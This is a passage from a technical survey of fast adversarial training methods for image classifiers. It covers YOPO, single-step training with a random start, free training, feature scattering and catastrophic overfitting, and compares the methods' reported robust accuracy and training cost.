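Both versions of YOPO take fifteen attack steps, but YOPO-3-5 refreshes p less often, and its robust accuracy was five points lower. This is consistent with an outdated p weakening the attack.

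YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as ten-step PGD, but more of the speedup came from running fewer epochs than from making fewer passes in each one. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD for 105 epochs and YOPO for 40, which accounts for a factor of 2.6. Each epoch took 25.8 minutes with PGD and 11.9 with YOPO, a factor of 2.2, which matches the reduction from eleven passes to five. They argued that YOPO converges in fewer epochs because it uses the weight gradient from every pass, but they did not report a 40-epoch PGD run, which would have tested this. Their TRADES experiments give a cleaner estimate because every method ran for 105 epochs. In those experiments, YOPO cut the time from 633 to 259 minutes and raised robust accuracy from 44.5% to 46.1%.

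The comparison with free training was also uneven because YOPO used a wider network and larger batches than Shafahi and colleagues had used in their main experiments. With the same network and batch size, and ten replays, Shafahi and colleagues reached 48.03%, against YOPO's 47.98%.

### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues started from a puzzle about free training. Each of its attack steps is an FGSM step of full size, yet the resulting networks resist PGD, while networks trained on plain FGSM do not. One difference is that free training begins each batch with a leftover perturbation instead of zero. A perturbation made for other images should be of little use in itself, so they guessed that any start other than zero would work. Their method needs two passes per weight update:

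1. Draw a random perturbation for every pixel value, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Run one forward-backward pass on the perturbed images to get the pixel gradient.
3. Move each value by α = 1.25ε along the sign of its gradient, then clip the total change to the budget.
4. Run a second pass on the result and update the weights.

With a budget of 8/255, the step is 10/255. If a pixel value starts three levels above the original and its gradient is positive, the step takes it to 13, and clipping brings it back to 8. A value that starts six levels below ends four above. The 62.5% of values that start above −2 finish at the edge of the budget, and the rest finish between 2 and 8. Plain FGSM puts every value at the edge.

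Wong and colleagues isolated the effect of the attack's starting point by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and varying only that point and the step size. Each run took about 12 minutes on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU. They tested the networks against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Start | Step size | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
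| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0 | 42.4 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |

The zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a term that Wong and colleagues introduced. A random start raised robustness from zero to 44%, and the slightly longer step added two points. A step of 16/255 removed the benefit because it is long enough to carry every pixel value to the edge of the allowed range from any starting point. The perturbations then look like those of plain FGSM again.

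Tramèr and colleagues had also tried a random first step, with poor results. To find out why their own version did better, Wong and colleagues ran each variant ten times on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The older method averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Drawing the start uniformly from the whole allowed region raised the average to 72.9%. Doubling the gradient step did not help on its own, but combined with the uniform start it raised the average to 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

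To test whether these networks masked their gradients, Wong and colleagues used formal verification, which computes the exact robust accuracy of a network small enough to analyse. On a small MNIST network with a budget of 0.1, single-step training gave a verified robust accuracy of 96.8%, and PGD training gave 96.7%. Verification was too slow at the full budget of 0.3, where the evidence is less favourable. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on Wong and colleagues' MNIST network and found a robust accuracy of 82.9%, down from the reported 88.8%, while the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost only about one point.

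The method became a standard baseline. *SORA* (2026) still describes it with the same recommended step of 10/255.

### How much of the speed came from the attack

Wong and colleagues reported training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with nearly 83 hours for Mądry and colleagues' code on the same hardware. Most of the difference comes from a smaller network and two general training techniques they took from DAWNBench, a competition to train networks quickly and cheaply.

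A cyclic learning rate rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero. It lets a CIFAR-10 network reach good accuracy in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Mixed-precision arithmetic does much of the calculation with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which is faster on recent GPUs and uses less memory.

Wong and colleagues then gave all three methods the same techniques and the same network, and looked for the shortest schedule that reached 45%.

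| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| Single step, random start | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |

The times per epoch are close to the 8 to 1 to 2 ratio expected from the pass counts. In total, PGD and free training each took the equivalent of 80 single-pass runs through the data, and single-step training took 30. The overall speed-up over the original PGD code was about 780-fold. The change of network and the faster training recipe account for a factor of about 280, and the single step accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8.

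The low target also makes the single step look better than it is. Wong and colleagues called their method as effective as PGD training, but they compared it with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published. Their own seven-step network, trained for 40 epochs with the new techniques, reached 50.7%, against 46.1% for the single step. The seven-step network took 69 minutes to train, and the single-step network took 12.

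They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet using four RTX 2080 Ti cards and compared it with free training, which they reran on the same machine.

| Budget | Training | Clean | PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Single step | 60.9 | 43.4 | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.4 | 43.3 | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | Single step | 55.5 | 30.2 | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.4 | 31.1 | 52.2 |

Robust accuracy was about equal, but clean accuracy was three to five points higher with free training. The training times are also not directly comparable, because the single-step run used mixed precision and the free run did not. With mixed precision, free training took 38.8 hours, which reduces the single-step method's speed advantage from 4.3-fold to 3.2-fold.

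Much of the remaining speed advantage comes from a shorter schedule and smaller images. The single-step network trained for 15 epochs, equivalent to 30 single-pass runs through the data, compared with 92 for free training. Its first six epochs used images reduced to 160 pixels and took 20 minutes each, while the last three epochs on full-size images took 96 minutes each. When Wong and colleagues ran free training on the same schedule with the same number of passes, its robust accuracy at 4/255 dropped from 31.1% to between 27% and 28%, below the 30.2% for single-step training. They cautioned that they had not tuned the schedule for free training, but the result suggests that single-step training works better on short schedules, which is a practical advantage.

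### Whether training needs a strong attack

The theoretical argument for PGD is that training should use perturbations as close as possible to the worst one. Wong and colleagues concluded instead that training can use a rough attack, provided that its perturbations span the whole allowed region, although testing a network still requires strong attacks.

FGSM with a zero start changes every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down. A network can learn to resist these extreme changes but remain vulnerable to smaller ones, which PGD will then find. Wong and colleagues saw signs of this in a collapsed network, where successful perturbations contained more intermediate values than those against a robust network, which were mostly at ±ε. With a random start, each image gets a different perturbation in every epoch, including many intermediate values. If these perturbations eventually reach every weak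 region, training can remove the weaknesses without finding the worst perturbation for any single image.

Free training is a difficulty for Wong and colleagues' explanation of why Tramèr and colleagues' method failed. They blamed the restricted set of values that the method's perturbations can take, but free training has the same restriction and still produces robust networks. The perturbation in free training starts at zero and moves in steps of exactly ε, so each pixel can change only by −ε, 0 or ε, except where its value is cut off at black or white.

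Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested the coverage argument in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against ten-step PGD, but pushed every pixel change to −ε or ε before each weight update, so the network never trained on intermediate values. Its robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. Training therefore doesn't need to cover the intermediate values when the attack takes several steps.

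They suggested that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller. FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss, and the leading error of that approximation grows with the square of the perturbation's length. With a step of 1.25ε from a random start, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

ε · √(1/3 + 1.25²/2 − 1.25³/6) ≈ 0.89ε,

or about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. Squaring 0.89 gives 0.79, so the error shrinks by about a fifth. If this is the reason, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should do as well, and it did. With early stopping, it reached 45.4%, against 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step.

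These experiments are strong evidence against coverage as the explanation, but they do little to weaken the practical claim. At this budget, training with a single gradient step did produce networks with about nine-tenths of the robust accuracy of PGD training. The claim that a rough solution to the inner problem loses nothing is harder to defend, since Wong and colleagues' own PGD network was more than four points better.

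### Early comparisons by other groups

Li and colleagues compared the methods in 2020, after Rice and colleagues had shown the value of early stopping. They trained wide networks on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, all on a single RTX 2080 Ti with mixed precision. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, then training time in minutes.

| Data | PGD, early stopping | Free, m = 8 | Single step, random start |
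|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.1 (998) | 46.1 (359) | 46.4 (82) |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.6 (1,014) | 25.4 (363) | 27.5 (104) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.6 (2,100) | 14.3 (744) | 20.0 (195) |

On CIFAR-10, PGD led both free training and single-step training by almost eight points in robust accuracy. Single-step training was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 55.7% against 61.9% for PGD. Free training looked weakest overall. It was no more robust than single-step training on any of the three datasets and took about four times as long, largely because it made 200 passes through the data instead of 60.

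Li and colleagues gave two reasons for the gap on CIFAR-10. The single-step attack is weaker, and they could use it only with a short cyclic schedule because longer runs ended in collapse. They therefore used single-step training with half the budget and a safeguard against collapse for the first 70 epochs, then switched to PGD for fewer than ten. On CIFAR-10 this reached 55.1% in 238 minutes, slightly better than using PGD throughout and about four times as fast. Solving the inner problem accurately may therefore matter mainly near the end of training. Part of the gain could come from the smaller early budget, but when they gave full PGD training the same budgets on a smaller network, it improved by only 0.4 points.

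As another check, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 networks that the groups had released. Because the networks differ in size, the ranking is only weak evidence of how the training methods compare.

| Network | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 58.0 | 53.4 |
| YOPO | 48.0 | 44.8 |
| PGD, 7 steps (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0 | 44.0 |
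| Single step, random start | 46.1 | 43.2 |
| Free | 46.2 | 41.5 |

All the fast methods kept most of their reported robustness, so they had not simply masked their gradients. Free training lost the most, falling from slightly ahead of the network of Mądry and colleagues to more than two points behind it. These comparisons do not include the later single-step methods, some of which match or surpass PGD training in *FastAT Benchmark*.

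Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether the single step also works when the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so that an attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The sign of the gradient is no longer the best direction under this limit, so their attack follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. They trained ResNet-50 networks for 150 epochs with the same conventional schedule for every method, so cyclic learning rates did not contribute to the speed-up.

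In Goodwin and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with two V100 GPUs, ordinary training took 1.2 hours, single-step training 2.9 and seven-step training 9.1. The ratios were similar on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes. The single-step networks were more accurate under small perturbations and the seven-step networks under large ones. Spreading each batch over eight GPUs cut seven-step training on CIFAR-10 to 3.0 hours, about as long as single-step training took on two.

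## The case for feature scattering

Free training, YOPO and single-step training compute fewer gradients than PGD training, but they all use the correct label to decide how to change an image. Zhang and Wang argued that using the label this way is itself a problem. Their attack works without labels and perturbs a whole batch of images together in one gradient step. In their tests, networks trained with it had much higher robust accuracy than PGD-trained ones.

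### Objections to label-guided perturbations

An attack that increases the loss pushes an image towards the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training*, describe how this distorts the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space that real images occupy. The perturbations tilt the manifold where the boundary is close and shrink it where the boundary is further away. The network then trains on data with a different shape from the real data, which may make it less accurate.

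Different images also share many of their adversarial directions, so label-guided attacks tend to push images into the same areas. This makes the perturbed images less varied than they could be. A single-step attack can also leak the label. Label-guided attacks compute each image's perturbation separately, without using the similarities and differences between images in a batch.

Zhang and Wang illustrated these geometric intuitions with an example but did not prove them. A reviewer of their paper also pointed out simpler ways to avoid label leaking, such as using a guessed label in the attack.

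### Bilateral adversarial training

The same two researchers had already tried to repair single-step training with a method that still used labels. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) changed both the image and the label during training. They had noticed that using a weaker training attack barely reduced robustness. Under a 100-step attack, a CIFAR-10 network trained against two PGD steps of 8/255 classified 46.2% of images correctly, compared with 47.2% for one trained against seven steps of 2/255.

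They also found that adversarially trained networks had much smaller gradients with respect to the pixels, with a mean squared length of 3.8, compared with 395 for an ordinary network. Wang and Zhang took this as a sign that small gradients make a network robust, because they give gradient-based attacks little information. However, gradient masking can also produce small gradients, so they are weak evidence that adversarial examples have disappeared.

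Bilateral training perturbs each image with one step towards the most confusing class, which is the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. The step starts from a random point within the budget. To test these two choices, Wang and Zhang trained six CIFAR-10 networks against different single-step attacks. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent.

| Direction of training attack | Start | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
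|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the correct class | clean image | 55.2 | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| Away from the correct class | random | 89.8 | 55.8 | 48.0 |
| Towards the least likely class | clean image | 92.6 | 97.9 | 0.0 |
| Towards the least likely class | random | 91.4 | 46.6 | 36.0 |
| Towards the most confusing class | clean image | 86.4 | 70.7 | 40.3 |
| Towards the most confusing class | random | 89.9 | 62.6 | 48.4 |

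The network in the top row classified almost every FGSM image correctly but only 55.2% of clean ones, an extreme case of label leaking. A random start alone prevented this. Wang and Zhang published this result more than a year before Wong and colleagues built their own method around the random start. With a random start, targeting the most confusing class raised robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD only from 42.9% to 43.4%.

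Changing the labels had a much larger effect. Ordinary training gives the correct class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. Wang and Zhang take a share ε_y from the correct class and divide it among the wrong ones. With n classes, wrong class k receives

y′ₖ = ε_y/(n − 1) · (vₖ − v_MC + γ) / (v̄ − v_MC + γ), where vₖ = −log pₖ.

Here pₖ is the network's probability for class k, v̄ is the mean of v over the wrong classes, v_MC is its value for the most confusing class, and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. Suppose a problem has four classes and the network gives the three wrong ones probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With ε_y = 0.3, their targets become about 0.0004, 0.1 and 0.2, and the correct class keeps 0.7. The least likely class receives the largest share because this raises the loss most. If all the wrong classes are equally likely, they receive equal shares, and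 the formula reduces to label smoothing, a common technique that puts some of the target probability on the wrong classes.

Label smoothing with ε_y = 0.5 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.4% to 53.3%, and adversarial labels raised it to 55.3%. Longer training with adversarial labels raised it to 57.8%. The labels also raised the accuracy of seven-step PGD training from 47.6% to 53.2%. Much of bilateral training's advantage over PGD training therefore came from the labels, which PGD training could also use.

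The best CIFAR-10 result came from training with half the usual budget, 4/255, and testing at 8/255. This network reached 63.7% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 60.7% when the attack used the margin loss. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, training with a single attack step led to severe label leaking and gradient masking, so Wang and Zhang used two. Training a ResNet-50 took about two days on eight GPUs. It classified 58.9% of clean images correctly, but only 4.0% after a 100-step untargeted attack.

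### The distance between two batches

Feature scattering takes the label out of the attack altogether. In its place, the attack needs a measure of how far a perturbed batch has moved from the clean one. The features that Zhang and Wang compare are the network's logits, so each CIFAR-10 image has a feature vector f(x) of ten numbers. For a clean image xᵢ and a perturbed image x′ⱼ, the cost is one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors:

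c(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) = 1 − f(xᵢ)·f(x′ⱼ) / (‖f(xᵢ)‖ ‖f(x′ⱼ)‖).

The cost is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Their lengths make no difference, so doubling all the logits of an image leaves its costs unchanged.

The optimal transport distance turns these pairwise costs into one number for the whole batch. Each of the n clean images has a weight of 1/n, and a matching T divides that weight among the perturbed images, with Tᵢⱼ going from clean image i to perturbed image j. Every perturbed image must also receive 1/n in total. The distance is the cost of the cheapest such matching:

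D = min over T of Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ c(xᵢ, x′ⱼ).

For example, suppose a batch has two images with clean features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attack moves these features to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so the cost between the first clean image and its attacked version is 1 − (1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6) = 0.2. The four costs are as follows.

| | Perturbed image 1, (0.8, 0.6) | Perturbed image 2, (0.6, 0.8) |
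|---|---|---|
| Clean image 1, (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Clean image 2, (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Matching each image to its own perturbed version gives a total of ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2. Matching each to the other's version gives 0.4, and a mixture gives something in between. The optimal transport distance is the smallest of these totals, 0.2.

Suppose the attack swaps the two results, so that image 1 ends at (0.6, 0.8) and image 2 at (0.8, 0.6). The optimal matching pairs each clean image with the other's perturbed version, so the distance is still 0.2. Matching each image to itself would give 0.4. In a two-class problem where the features are logits, the network classified both images correctly before the swap and misclassifies both after it, but the optimal transport distance is the same. If the attack gave each image the other's clean features, the network would misclassify both and the distance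 would fall to zero.

The distance measures how much the batch changes as a whole, which suits Zhang and Wang's aim of shifting attention from the decision boundary to the structure of the data. But an attack that maximises this distance may miss perturbations that fool the network, because swapping the features of two classes does not increase the distance.

### Finding the matching with the Sinkhorn algorithm

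Computing the exact optimal matching at every weight update would be slow, so Zhang and Wang use an approximation called the Sinkhorn algorithm. It adds a term to the total cost that favours spreading each image's weight over several partners:

min over T of Σᵢ Σⱼ [ Tᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ + λ Tᵢⱼ (log Tᵢⱼ − 1) ].

The constant λ controls how much the matching spreads out. The solution has the form Tᵢⱼ = aᵢ exp(−cᵢⱼ/λ) bⱼ, where aᵢ is an unknown multiplier for each row and bⱼ is one for each column. The algorithm scales the rows so that each sums to 1/n, then scales the columns in the same way. Scaling the columns changes the row sums slightly, so the algorithm alternates between the two until the sums settle. This takes only multiplication and division, which GPUs do quickly.

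In the two-image example with λ = 0.1, the algorithm matches each image to its own version with a weight of 0.44 and to the other image's version with a weight of 0.06. This matching gives a distance of 0.224, slightly above the exact value of 0.2. With λ = 0.01, the value Zhang and Wang used, the weight on the other image's version drops to about a billionth and the distance is effectively 0.2.

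Even so, a small λ does not always produce one-to-one matching. A batch of 60 CIFAR-10 images has about six per class, and a trained network tends to give images of the same class similar logits. With λ = 0.01, an image whose transport cost is only 0.01 higher than the best partner's still has exp(−0.01/0.01), or about 37%, of that partner's weight before the rows and columns are scaled. The step can then push a perturbed image away from several similar clean images instead of only from its own original.

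### The training algorithm

One weight update runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, run the clean images through the network and record their features.
2. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value, and compute the features of the noisy images.
3. Calculate the cosine cost between every clean image and every noisy one, and find the matching T with the Sinkhorn algorithm.
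4. Holding T fixed, compute the gradient of the total cost with respect to the pixels of the noisy images. Move each value by ε along the sign of its gradient, then clip the total change to the budget.
5. Feed the resulting images to the network with their true labels, softened by label smoothing, and update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy.

The method uses the labels only in the last step. Holding T fixed in step 4 is a shortcut, since the best matching changes as the images move. The reasoning behind it is the same as for Danskin's theorem, because a small change in T has almost no effect on the cost at the best matching.

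The noise in step 2 is essential. Without it, the perturbed batch would be identical to the clean one, and the distance between them would be zero, its minimum. The gradient at a smooth minimum is also zero, so its sign would give no direction and the images would not move. For example, if the perturbation turns a single image's feature vector by an angle φ, the distance between the clean and perturbed features is 1 − cos φ. Its slope is sin φ, which is zero at φ = 0. The slope is about 0.1 at φ = 0.1 and about −0.1 at φ = −0.1, so the gradient step turns the vector further in whichever direction the noise turned it.

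With many pixels, the step also favors some directions in the noise over others. If g(x) is the feature vector scaled to length 1 and J is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixels, then for a small perturbation δ, the cost of matching an image to its perturbed copy is about ½‖Jδ‖², and its gradient is JᵀJδ. Multiplying the noise by JᵀJ strengthens the parts the features respond to most and weakens the rest. The result depends on the noise, so an image receives a different perturbation each time, even if the weights have hardly changed. This fits Zhang and Wang's description of their perturbations as more effective than random ones but less constrained than label-guided ones.

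A feature scattering update takes two full forward-backward passes, one for the attack and one for the weights, plus a forward pass on the clean images. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward one, so the total is roughly 2⅓ forward-backward passes, compared with 2 for single-step training and 8 for seven-step PGD training. The Sinkhorn algorithm adds little computation, because for a batch of 60 it works on a table of only 3,600 numbers.

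Zhang and Wang trained for 200 epochs, which takes about as much computation as 467 single passes through the data. Seven-step PGD training on the same schedule would need 1,600. But Wong and colleagues' shortest single-step schedule needed only 30, so feature scattering takes little computation per update but is not among the fastest methods overall.

### A bilevel problem

In Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula, the attack maximises the same loss that training minimises. Feature scattering uses two different quantities:

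min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ), where x′₁, …, x′ₙ maximise D within the budget.

This is a bilevel problem, in which the solution of one optimization constrains another and each has its own objective. A min-max problem is the special case in which the two objectives are the same.

Feature scattering lacks the guarantee that motivated PGD training. Even a perfect solution to its inner problem guarantees nothing about the highest loss, because the perturbation that moves the features furthest may not be the one that causes the most errors.

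The weight update also loses its justification. When the weights change, the attack's solution moves, and this movement affects the loss at the rate

(∂L/∂x′) · (dx′/dθ).

Danskin's theorem justifies omitting this term when the attack maximises the loss. Feature scattering maximises D instead, so the loss may still change as the images move, but Zhang and Wang's update omits the term anyway. For example, if the loss is δ − θ and the perturbation that maximises D is δ = θ, raising θ with δ held fixed appears to reduce the loss. But δ rises with θ, so the loss stays at zero.

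These gaps matter less in practice than they may seem to, because PGD doesn't find the true maximum either. Zhang and Wang could reasonably reply that a network learns more from varied perturbations than from a slightly better approximation of the worst one. They tried to support the method with a theorem describing feature scattering as a form of regularization that couples the images in a batch. Reviewers accepted the paper but agreed that the theorem was meaningless and recommended removing it. The theorem left "coupled" undefined, and adding an arbitrarily small term can make any uncoupled penalty coupled. The case for feature scattering therefore depends on its experimental results.

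### Reported results

Zhang and Wang trained WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, with a budget of 8/255 and a label smoothing of 0.5. This smoothing gives the correct class a target of 0.5 and each of the nine wrong CIFAR-10 classes about 0.056. For comparison, they trained networks against seven-step PGD and quoted their earlier results for bilateral training. In the table below, CW is PGD on the margin loss, and all figures are percentages.

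| Data | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 85.7 | 44.9 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bilateral | 91.2 | 57.5 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering | 90.0 | 70.5 | 60.6 |
| SVHN | PGD, 7 steps | 93.9 | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| SVHN | Bilateral | 94.1 | 53.9 | 48.9 |
| SVHN | Feature scattering | 96.2 | 62.9 | 50.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 7 steps | 59.9 | 22.6 | 23.0 |
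| CIFAR-100 | Bilateral | 68.2 | 26.7 | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Feature scattering | 73.9 | 47.2 | 30.6 |

On CIFAR-10, feature scattering was almost 26 points more accurate than PGD training under 20-step PGD and 15 points more accurate under the margin-loss attack. Its 60.6% accuracy under the margin-loss attack was still four points above the 56.6% reported for TRADES, then the leading method. The PGD networks in this comparison could have been stronger, since Rice and colleagues later reached 57.7% with early stopping and a wide network, but feature scattering would still have been well ahead under 20-step PGD.

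Robust networks usually do worse on ordinary images, but feature scattering also had higher clean accuracy than PGD training on all three datasets, by 14 points on CIFAR-100. Zhang and Wang's account of the data manifold predicts this, because perturbations that distort the data less should reduce clean accuracy less. But perturbations that are easier to resist would have the same effect, and the narrower lead under the margin-loss attack was an early sign of the much lower robustness that AutoAttack later found.

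Zhang and Wang (2019) released their training code and a trained CIFAR-10 network, so others could test their claims directly.

### Where the improvement came from

Feature scattering combines an attack that doesn't use labels with a matching that links the images in a batch. A reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper asked them to separate these two ideas more clearly. Their CIFAR-10 experiments partly do this by replacing one component at a time and keeping the other training settings the same.

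| Perturbation during training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.3 | 29.9 | 26.2 |
| Guided by the label | 86.9 | 56.0 | 50.3 |
| Features, each image matched to itself | 87.4 | 57.5 | 50.6 |
| Features, each image matched equally to all | 90.0 | 57.1 | 51.4 |
| Features, optimal transport matching | 90.0 | 70.5 | 60.6 |

Matching each image to itself removes the label from the attack but still treats the images independently. This raised accuracy under the margin-loss attack by only 0.3 points over the label-guided version, and optimal transport matching added another ten points. On these figures, nearly all of the improvement comes from the relationships between images and very little from avoiding the label. That fits poorly with Zhang and Wang's emphasis on label leaking, especially since the label-guided version was already more robust than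 their PGD-trained network.

They also trained a network with an attack that pushes each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes it harder to infer the correct label from the perturbation. This network reached 48.5% accuracy under the same margin-loss attack, about three points above their standard PGD training and 12 points below feature scattering.

Batch size also mattered. Under 100-step PGD, robust accuracy was 58.7% with batches of 40 images, 62.7% with 50 and 68.4% with 60, and stayed at about that level with 70 and 80. Zhang and Wang attribute the improvement to larger batches making it easier to match features. The result supports the importance of matching, but batch size also affects the number and noisiness of weight updates. Testing PGD training with similar batch sizes would have shown how much of the improvement came from those effects.

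Label smoothing made the largest difference of all. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent, for several amounts of smoothing.

| Label smoothing | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.8 | 46.4 | 46.1 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 47.4 |
| Feature scattering | 35.3 | 56.2 | 61.8 | 58.9 | 68.4 | 71.2 | 69.7 |

Without label smoothing, feature scattering was almost ten points less robust than PGD training. With a smoothing of 0.5, it was 22 points more robust than PGD training, which gained just over one point from the smoothing. Zhang and Wang considered smoothing a necessary part of the method. Scattering the features makes the classes more diffuse, so in their view the labels should be more diffuse too. They compared this to mixup, which also softens the labels.

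This explanation is plausible, but the result weakens the claim that the perturbations themselves make the network robust. A reviewer said they had not seen such heavy smoothing in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 before. The figures also fall by three points between 0.3 and 0.4, then rise by almost ten at 0.5. If some of this is due to chance differences between training runs, small differences between the matching schemes may mean little, although the ten-point advantage of optimal transport is harder to dismiss.

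### Adversarial interpolation training

Haichao Zhang and Wei Xu later developed a related method that doesn't use optimal transport. They published an implementation and a trained CIFAR-10 network as *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"*. The method pairs each image with another from the same batch, adds random noise, and takes one step of size ε that moves the first image's features towards those of the second. Like feature scattering, it uses the cosine cost and chooses the perturbation without the labels, but it gives each image a specific target.

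The training label moves away from the partner's class. With ten classes and a label budget of 0.5, the image keeps half of its original label, and the other half is split equally among the nine classes other than the partner's. For a cat image paired with a truck, the target is about 0.56 for cat, zero for truck and 0.056 for each of the other eight classes. The network therefore learns to give truck no probability when the attack has made the cat's features more like a truck's.

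Zhang and Xu reported 68.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 100-step PGD attack that used the margin loss. This was eight percentage points higher than feature scattering, with almost the same clean accuracy.

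## Why single-step training suddenly loses its robustness

Single-step training can work for many epochs and then fail within one. The network's accuracy under multi-step attacks such as PGD falls to almost zero, while its accuracy under the training attack rises. PGD accuracy drops to zero even on the training images, so the network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the data. Wong and colleagues saw this catastrophic overfitting in several failed variants of FGSM training and suggested that it had also caused earlier attempts to fail.

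In a CIFAR-10 run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, an 18-layer network's PGD accuracy on test images fell from 40.1% to zero around epoch 23 of 30, while its FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

The perturbation budget strongly affects the risk of collapse. Over 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of about 6/255. Starting from a random point extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger budgets, so taking more than one step does not always prevent the problem.

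Results on ImageNet are less clear. FGSM training did not collapse there at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat these runs with other random seeds, so the difference may be due to chance.

### One collapse at close range

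Most researchers test robustness once per epoch, which is too rarely to see how a collapse unfolds. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked a collapse more closely in an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Its robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds.

Measured once per epoch, accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan then retrained the network and saved its weights every 25 batches. The fall took about 75 batches, or roughly a fifth of an epoch at the usual 128 images per batch.

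In another series, with checkpoints every 100 batches, he compared the last healthy weights with the first collapsed ones.

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of zero means that the training attack now moved images at right angles to the PGD attack, so no longer in a direction that would fool the network. The network was therefore in effect training on clean images, which would explain why its clean accuracy rose.

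The attack weakened before robustness fell. The cosine, measured every 50 batches, dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD accuracy fell only afterward. Pan found no equally reliable warning in measurements taken once per epoch. Statistical signs of instability preceded only 3 of 11 collapses in an earlier benchmark, and 15-point gaps between FGSM and PGD accuracy also appeared in runs that did not collapse.

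A weak test can miss the collapse. In one case of gradient masking, the network's accuracy rose to 86% under three PGD steps of 2/255, but ten steps defeated it.

The collapse also spread across images in a partly predictable order. Pan tracked 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of the initially robust ones failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures had a smaller median logit lead for the correct class, 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the rest. A second training run gave a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

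*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found a related pattern by training on different subsets of CIFAR-10. As the attack's step size increased, the subsets with the largest gradients collapsed first. Both results suggest that collapse begins with images where small changes easily alter the network's output.

Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which kept a PGD accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. This may be largely because the average lags behind the current weights. Each update gave the new weights a share of 0.0005 in the average, so the last 100 updates made up only about 5% of it. In the benchmark's runs on CIFAR-10, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights in 4 of 11 cases and did not collapse before training ended in the other 7. On CIFAR-100, it eventually collapsed in all nine cases for which Pan could recover the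 data.

### The loss of local linearity

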